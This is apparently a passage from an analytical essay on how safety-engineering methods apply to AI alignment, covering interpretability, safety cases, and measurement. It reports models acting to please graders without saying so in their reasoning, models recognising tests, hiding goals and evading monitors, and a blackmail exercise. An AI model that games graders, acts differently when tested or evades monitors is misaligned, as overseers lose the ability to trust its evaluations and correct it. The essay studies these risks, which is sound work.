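The problem described in Finding 3-7 of the 2025 report, that developers cannot check some key assumptions about their data before deployment, is more severe for alignment research. Developers who learn that an object classifier will encounter delivery robots can add photographs of them to the training data, but no test can include the condition of not being a test. Developers can make tests more realistic, as engineers do to reduce what the committee calls *sim-to-real shift*, the difference between simulated training data and the real world. However, a capable model might search for the differences that remain, which an object classifier does not do. Running more ordinary tests therefore cannot close this gap, which requires evidence from actual use or from inside the model.

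### Partial explanations

Safety engineers want to trace each error to its cause, but the 2025 committee found this virtually impossible for foundation models. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, have spent years on the problem. Two leading teams have now given up complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

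Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

These tools are increasingly needed because it is getting harder to learn a model's reasons from its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. In the o3 experiments, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models acted to please the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but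 wrote about the grader in only 30 to 32 percent, so someone reading the reasoning would miss some cases.

A partial explanation can still be useful. Accident investigators do not need to explain everything about an aircraft to find out why it crashed, and Lindsey's team now does similar work after incidents like the one in July. Approving a system in advance is harder, because nobody knows yet which part of its behavior will need explaining.

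### Safety cases for frontier models

The 2025 committee gives UL 4600, which covers autonomous products such as driverless trucks, as its example of a standard for safety cases. Anthropic has begun to publish comparable cases for its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

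Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. They include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects all of a model's behavior is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

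The main benefit of a safety case is that a reviewer can challenge each claim separately. But these claims use words such as "unlikely" where an engineer would give a failure rate, so nobody can check them against a target of one in a billion.

Some of the claims may also fail together, just as backup sensors can all fail in fog. The third claim rests on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones. Models' awareness of being tested could weaken both, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal and a 1 in 10 chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If the two are independent, the risk is 1 in 1,000. But a model that can hide a goal from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If the safeguards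 fail against such a model nine times in ten, the risk rises to 9 in 1,000.

Outside reviews of frontier models have not always been as independent as the verification the National Academies committee wanted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted report and other materials when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places. For the August case, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, and they called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps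 in the argument but cannot verify the evidence behind it.

### The dispute over measurement

A safety engineer could fairly object that alignment researchers lack a measurable requirement. People can test whether a car stops for pedestrians, but they cannot directly test whether a model has the intended goal. The Academies' committee on human-AI teaming found the meaning of goal alignment unclear. Striking demonstrations do not provide a measurable requirement either. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic alignment researcher who said the point of the blackmail exercise was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a legitimate aim, but a scenario chosen for its impact cannot show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

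Alignment researchers increasingly accept the need to measure alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can claim progress without measuring it, and describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how useful a clear measure can be. They had AI agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already cover, such as deception and flattering users. The agents' best training methods also worked on larger models, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The paper acknowledges that other alignment problems have no such measure, including how to supervise work that people cannot judge reliably.

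Alignment researchers object that failure rates describe accidents, while a system that pursues a goal can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 percent of forbidden actions. If an agent attempts one by accident, the safeguard will almost certainly stop it. If the agent wants a result and tries 200 different routes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 87 percent. The danger also doesn't require a malfunction. In the July incident, it came from a model that was good at hacking and would have scored well on separate tests of each skill.

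This objection matters more for some systems than for others. We have little reason to suspect an object classifier of pursuing goals, so failure rates and calibration cover most of what can go wrong with it. An agent with internet access also needs these measurements, but they are not enough. Much of the concern is also about models that do not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 make that worry harder to dismiss, though they do not show how much of it will prove correct.

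### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

The National Science Foundation has tried to bring the fields together through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which it runs with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2025 Academies study. In 2023 and 2024, the National Science Foundation requested proposals for rigorous ways to make autonomous systems with learned components safe. Most of the researchers it selected came from control theory, formal verification or the study of computer-controlled physical systems.

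On February 26, 2025, they met researchers from machine learning theory and language processing at the University of Pennsylvania. George Pappas, who chaired the Academies committee, took part. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Science of Safe AI*, report that participants had no single definition of safety. They grouped the ones in use into three kinds:

| Safety with respect to | Example |
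|---|---|
| The system's state | A drone never hits the ceiling |
| Attackers | A small change to a picture does not fool a classifier |
| People | A system can explain what it will do and where its limits are |

Under the third kind, the participants said that a model that gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. This is very close to the concern about reward-seeking, and a failure rate could miss the problem because such a model might not have failed yet. But most of the research they proposed is about specifying requirements, verifying networks, monitoring systems in use and resisting attacks, and they did not propose a way to test a model that recognizes when it is being tested.

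Alur and colleagues argue that government should fund this research because safety is hard to profit from, so industry gives it less priority. Yet companies produced or helped produce much of the alignment evidence from 2026, partly because only they have access to unreleased versions of their models. Højmark and colleagues could not have compared early and late versions of o3 without OpenAI. Academic researchers would need similar access to repeat the experiment on other training runs, which is the most direct way to find out whether the trend in o3 is typical.
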